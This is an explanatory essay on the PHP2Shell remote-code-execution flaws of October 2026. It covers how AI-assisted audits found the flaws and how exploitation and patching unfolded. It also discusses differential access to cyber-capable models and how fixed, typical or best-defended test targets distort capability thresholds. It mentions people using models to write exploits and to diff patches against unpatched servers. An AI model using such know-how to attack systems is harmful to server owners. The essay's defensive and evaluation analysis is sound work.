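A well-kept network can become easier to attack without any change to it, because people keep finding flaws in the software it runs. This happened to much of the web in October 2026. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that PHP runs about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known. Fastly's *Added virtual patch for CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619* (2026), an advisory from a company that filters web traffic, lists every version before the 21 October releases as potentially affected.

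### A flaw that seemed unusable

Both flaws were in PHP's core engine, so a site could be vulnerable even if its own code was faultless. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains the root cause. When PHP runs out of memory during a request, it jumps to its clean-up routine and may leave half-built data behind. The routine treats this data as complete, and an attacker who controls its contents can make the server run commands.

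The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had not seen how anyone could exploit it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the security firm Calif began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, at the foundation's request, and had a way to exploit the problem by 11 August. OpenAI's researchers independently found the same cause that day. The security company Wiz started its own investigation on 19 August and reported its findings five days later, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*. Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

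People did part of this work. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes a Calif researcher who warns that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". But a Wiz researcher says nobody had fixed the problem because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". PHP's hardness had depended partly on the limits of human patience, and that hardness fell in August although the code had not changed since July.

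Leaving the flaws unrepaired would have been risky, even if they might have stayed harmless without AI, as Tom's Hardware suggests. Three teams found ways to exploit them within two weeks of each other, so a fourth team with worse intentions could have done the same. The repair took ten weeks because it required major changes to the engine.

### What happened when the fix came out

The plan was to keep the flaws secret until 22 October. On 20 October their reference numbers began to circulate online, and the PHP Foundation brought the release forward by a day. Amazon later found that someone had already tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, against one of its honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws.

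| Event | Time relative to the fix |
|---|---|
| First known attempt, against Amazon's honeypot | 4 days before |
| Cloudflare's firewall rules take effect | About 9 hours before |
| Cloudflare counts thousands of attempts | Over the 10 hours before |
| Tens of thousands | Within 45 minutes |
| Hundreds of thousands | Within 2 hours |
| Millions | By late that evening |
| First confirmed success, against a researcher's honeypot | 3 days after |
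| CISA lists the flaws as exploited | 5 days after |

The counts come from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince. Cloudflare can see attacks on many websites because it handles their traffic. But one scanner can produce thousands of attempts, and most of the attempts probably did no damage. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that on 26 October there was still no sign of widespread successful attacks. Palo Alto Networks had linked a breach at a European government body to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

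@IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) describes a report by the company Dream that attackers had broken into 25 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to gain full control. The devices' management pages were open to the internet, the same mistake that exposed the FortiGate firewalls.

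One reason for the small number of victims is a protection called address space layout randomisation, which moves a program's code to a different place in memory each time it runs. A researcher at Pluto Security told TechRadar, in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), that getting past it remotely is difficult and that most of the public exploits did not work reliably. Success also depends on how each server is set up. Kaspersky, cited by @IT, found that attackers had selected only 240 of about 19,000 devices as targets. However, the head of the security firm Trail of Bits says his company has an unpublished exploit that works against standard configurations with the protection on. A server that withstands the public exploits could therefore still be compromised with that one.

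Nobody has shown that AI drove the attacks. The Straits Times says it is unclear whether the attempts used AI, and Xataka finds no evidence that AI explains the 17 October attempt. AI apparently did help people write some of the later exploits. Many of the unreliable ones were "vibe coded", meaning someone had asked a model to write them.

### How a fix exposes those who don't install it

A patch hardens the servers that receive it, but it also shows where the flaw was. Attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out how to attack servers that have not been updated. AWS's security chief, CJ Moses, believes AI can cut this work to hours or even minutes, according to DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı*.

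A similar case in July supports the estimate of hours. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a serious flaw in WordPress, the popular website software, in about ten hours for about $25. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026) adds that attack tools were public within hours of the disclosure.

The formula from the first section shows how disclosure affects a population of targets. Suppose an ordinary attacker has a skill of 2 and every site starts with a hardness of 5, because the attacker would have to find the flaw alone. The attacker's chance of success is then 4.7% against any site. After disclosure, patched sites have a hardness of 6 and unpatched sites have a hardness of 1, so the chance falls to 1.8% against patched sites and rises to 73% against unpatched ones. If a quarter of sites have patched, the average chance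 is 55%, and it does not return to 4.7% until about 96% have patched. These numbers are invented and overstate how easy PHP2Shell was to exploit, but they show why publishing a fix can make the web as a whole easier to attack for a while.

How long that lasts depends on who installs the patch. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* followed websites that did not yet report a fixed version on 22 October, the day after the release.

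| Sites | Fixed two days after the release | Two weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Five networks where the hosting company updates PHP | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Cloud servers at four providers, where each owner updates PHP | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| Sites on PHP 5.4 to 8.1, all networks | Not given | 2.8% |

The cloud figures probably make owners look slower than they were, since the sample leaves out those who patched on the first day. Some systems also install a fix without changing the version number, but IPinfo checked how common the main ones were and concluded that they can't explain most of the gap.

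Censys, which scans the whole internet, found a similar pattern. A week after the release, Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported that Censys had counted 32.5 million services on vulnerable versions, 11.2 million on fixed ones, and another 60 million that did not report a version. Owners upgraded about 4.3 million services on each of the first two days after the release. By the following Monday the rate had dropped to about 346,000 a day, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. Roughly 24 million of the services that reported a version ran PHP 8.1 or older, which had no finished release to install. In early November about 29 million of 46 million services were still vulnerable.

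A site running a vulnerable version is not always exposed, because a firewall may block the attacks. Cloudflare blocked requests that tried to use the flaws by default for its customers, including those on free plans. Fastly offered a similar "virtual patch", but customers who had not chosen automatic protection had to switch it on themselves.

An Australian government body that met the Essential Eight's 48-hour deadline would have patched after the first millions of attempts but before the first confirmed success. Britain's Cyber Essentials allows 14 days, which would have left a site vulnerable well after attackers had working exploits. One round of prompt patching was not enough. On 23 October researchers found another PHP flaw that affected fully patched servers, and on 26 October the developers issued further updates for a flaw in a compression library that PHP uses. Another flaw followed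 in November, which Fastly's *Added virtual patch for CVE-2026-126714 (phpAfterShell), with protection against CVE-2026-115560* (2026) describes as allowing remote attackers to run code.

The American national database also published more new flaws, with over 17,000 a month in October and November, about four times the 2025 average. IPinfo's other cases suggest that few owners act just because a fix has been published. When Chrome announced that it would stop trusting a certificate used by many American universities, the share of the universities' addresses still using it fell from 88% to 9% in a week. After attacks on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, owners disconnected nine in ten of the exposed control pages there instead of updating them.

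### What AI has done for defenders

AI has made finding flaws much cheaper for defenders. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a British trial in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search their public code for a month. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in AI usage, or about £32 each. One critical flaw would have let a stranger run code on a government machine by posting a comment in the right format. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

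The £32 excludes the cost of staff time. Models produced possible flaws far faster than staff could check them, and other safeguards already covered some of the findings. If each finding took two hours to review at £50 an hour (invented figures), the review would have cost about £41,000, three times as much as the AI. The centre calls triage, deciding which findings are real and which matter most, "essential", and notes that somebody still has to fix the flaws the models find.

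AISI had the same difficulty when it searched its own platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three methods. Having a model read the source code was the easiest to set up and produced the most alarming reports, but many described flaws that were minor or impossible to exploit. This method took the most staff time, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort the reports. Letting a model attack the running system gave clearer results, because the model had to prove that a flaw could be exploited. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150. A basic commercial alarm system detected none of the automated activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it.

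In June, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also come to believe that models now find flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for defenders, launched in May in response to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak under which Calif audited PHP, pays for engineers to check findings before they reach the volunteers who maintain open-source software. In its first week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*, it worked with 19 projects and found hundreds of genuine bugs. It also counted 51 issues, 19 of them already fixed. A week is too short to judge the rate of repair, but it shows how quickly a backlog can form.

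Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September. OpenAI then promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support over six months to water and power suppliers, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security. The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, so it does not measure how much security the recipients will gain. An earlier offer of up to $1 million, made after the summer's attacks on water systems, helped utilities develop and confirm patches without interrupting the water supply.

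### Who should get the help first

If a model can find flaws like those in PHP, its developer has to decide who gets to use it first. One proposal, differential access, bases this decision on the model's abilities and on the defender's maturity and criticality. Maturity here means both having good security and being able to use a powerful model safely. Criticality includes how much other organisations depend on the defender.

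The developer would promote access to a low-risk model as widely as possible. It would manage access to a riskier one by vetting users and monitoring what they do. It would deny access to the most dangerous models by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. Defenders would generally have to be more mature to get access to stronger models.

The best-defended organizations may benefit first. A large bank has specialists who can use a restricted model the day it arrives, while a waterworks with no security staff may not qualify for access, even though its failure could do more harm. If attackers get similar models before the waterworks does, it will be worse off than before.

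The proposal partly addresses this by favouring defenders who protect others, such as software makers. A government could also use a restricted model to test the systems of organisations that aren't allowed to run it. The PHP figures are good evidence for helping these defenders first, because hosting companies updated almost all the sites in their care within two days without their customers needing any maturity. The figures also show the limit of this approach, since nobody was doing the same for the owners of self-run cloud servers.

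OpenAI's plan for future disclosures uses similar criteria. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) sets out its five stages:

- the software's maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, build a fix and use AI to look for ways around it;
- organisations that protect others, such as hosting companies and makers of firewalls, prepare in private;
- governments join;
- more distributors and operators hear about it;
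- the fix comes out, and the responders help people install it.

An organisation's place in the queue would depend on its protective role, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. The last condition again favours mature organisations, but a leak becomes more likely as more organisations know about a flaw. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the secret will hold 82% of the time with 20 organisations and 37% of the time with 100. The 1% is invented, but the PHP secret did leak, and a supplier published the fix in its own products a few hours early.

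Early access also gives only a temporary advantage. The British trial found that many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well if people organised the work properly. An attacker with a slightly older model could therefore search the same public code.

### Three meanings of "reasonably hardened"

All this makes it hard to tell what OpenAI means by "reasonably hardened". It could mean today's typical target, today's best, or a reference target that testers build once and never update. The table applies the first section's formula to all three, using invented hardness values and the same model, which gives an attacker a skill of 5. The reference target is a copy of the best defences on the first day, and the model crosses the threshold if the attacker succeeds more than half the time.

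| Meaning | Hardness at first | Success | Hardness a year later | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference target | 6 | 27% | 3 | 88% |
| Typical target | 4 | 73% | 4.5 | 62% |
| Best target | 6 | 27% | 7 | 12% |

On the first day, the model crosses the threshold only if "reasonably hardened" means typical. A year later, it also crosses the threshold based on the fixed target, although neither the model nor the target has changed. The target is easier to attack because a year's worth of its flaws are now public. A fully updated PHP server was a fair example of good practice on 20 October, but an exact copy was a poor example two days later.

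Testing against a fixed target therefore exaggerates how dangerous models are becoming, and the error grows with time. Developers can reduce it by holding the update rules constant instead of the software, for example by requiring testers to install every patch for a serious flaw within 48 hours. The target then receives patches for new flaws, but its hardness may still change.

Measuring models against the best-defended target has the opposite fault. If leading companies use AI to find and fix their flaws, the target may improve as fast as the models do, in which case no model would ever cross the threshold. AI has already helped harden the Firefox browser. A developer could truthfully report that its models were no closer to beating the best defences while those models broke into more and more neglected servers.

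The typical target is closest to the risk that most organisations face, but somebody has to keep measuring how hard it is to attack, and it can become easier overnight. On 21 October, millions of targets became easier to attack with the help of models that had been on the market for months. A developer that rates a model only at release would miss this, so a threshold based on typical targets would require retesting old models after an event like PHP2Shell. The average is also a poor measure of "typical" here. IPinfo found that 49% of the sites on supported versions had a fix after two weeks, but a few large hosting companies accounted for much of that. On the median network the share was 32%.

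### The snapshot rule and its cost

Irregular has a rule for this problem in FrontierCyber, its suite of tests on real products. It compares two models only if they ran on the same snapshot of the suite at the same time. A snapshot includes the challenges, the software versions and settings, the starting conditions, the scoring and the date. Runs in June and September are not comparable even on an identical snapshot, because flaws in the software may have become public in between, and the model tested later might look them up or remember them from training.

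The rule is sound, and the PHP case shows why it has to be so strict. Suppose a snapshot from September included a PHP website. A model that broke into it in early October would have found a zero-day or something close to one, but a model that broke into it in November might only have used published details of the flaws.

The drawback is that every comparison needs fresh runs of the older models. A developer that releases five models and wants to compare each new one with all its predecessors needs 15 sets of runs instead of five. These tests use racks of real phones and routers as well as computing time, and experts have to review many of the results. Some older models may no longer be available. It is also impossible to compare a figure that one company published in June with a rival's figure from September.

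The rule also doesn't fit the usual kind of threshold, such as "the model solves 40% of the challenges." That score would describe a different ability in each snapshot, so a developer could not set the limit in January and apply it in December. The rule does support relative statements, such as that GPT-6 Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions.

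Developers could link such comparisons, as statisticians do with prices when the goods in the shops change. If a second model solves twice as many challenges as the first in one snapshot, and a third solves twice as many as the second in the next, the third is very roughly four times as successful as the first. Each link adds error, and the method stops working once models solve nearly everything. Developers would get a long record of how fast models improve without having to assume that the targets had stayed the same. They would still need a separate test against current defences to see whether the newest model can break into a typical organisation.
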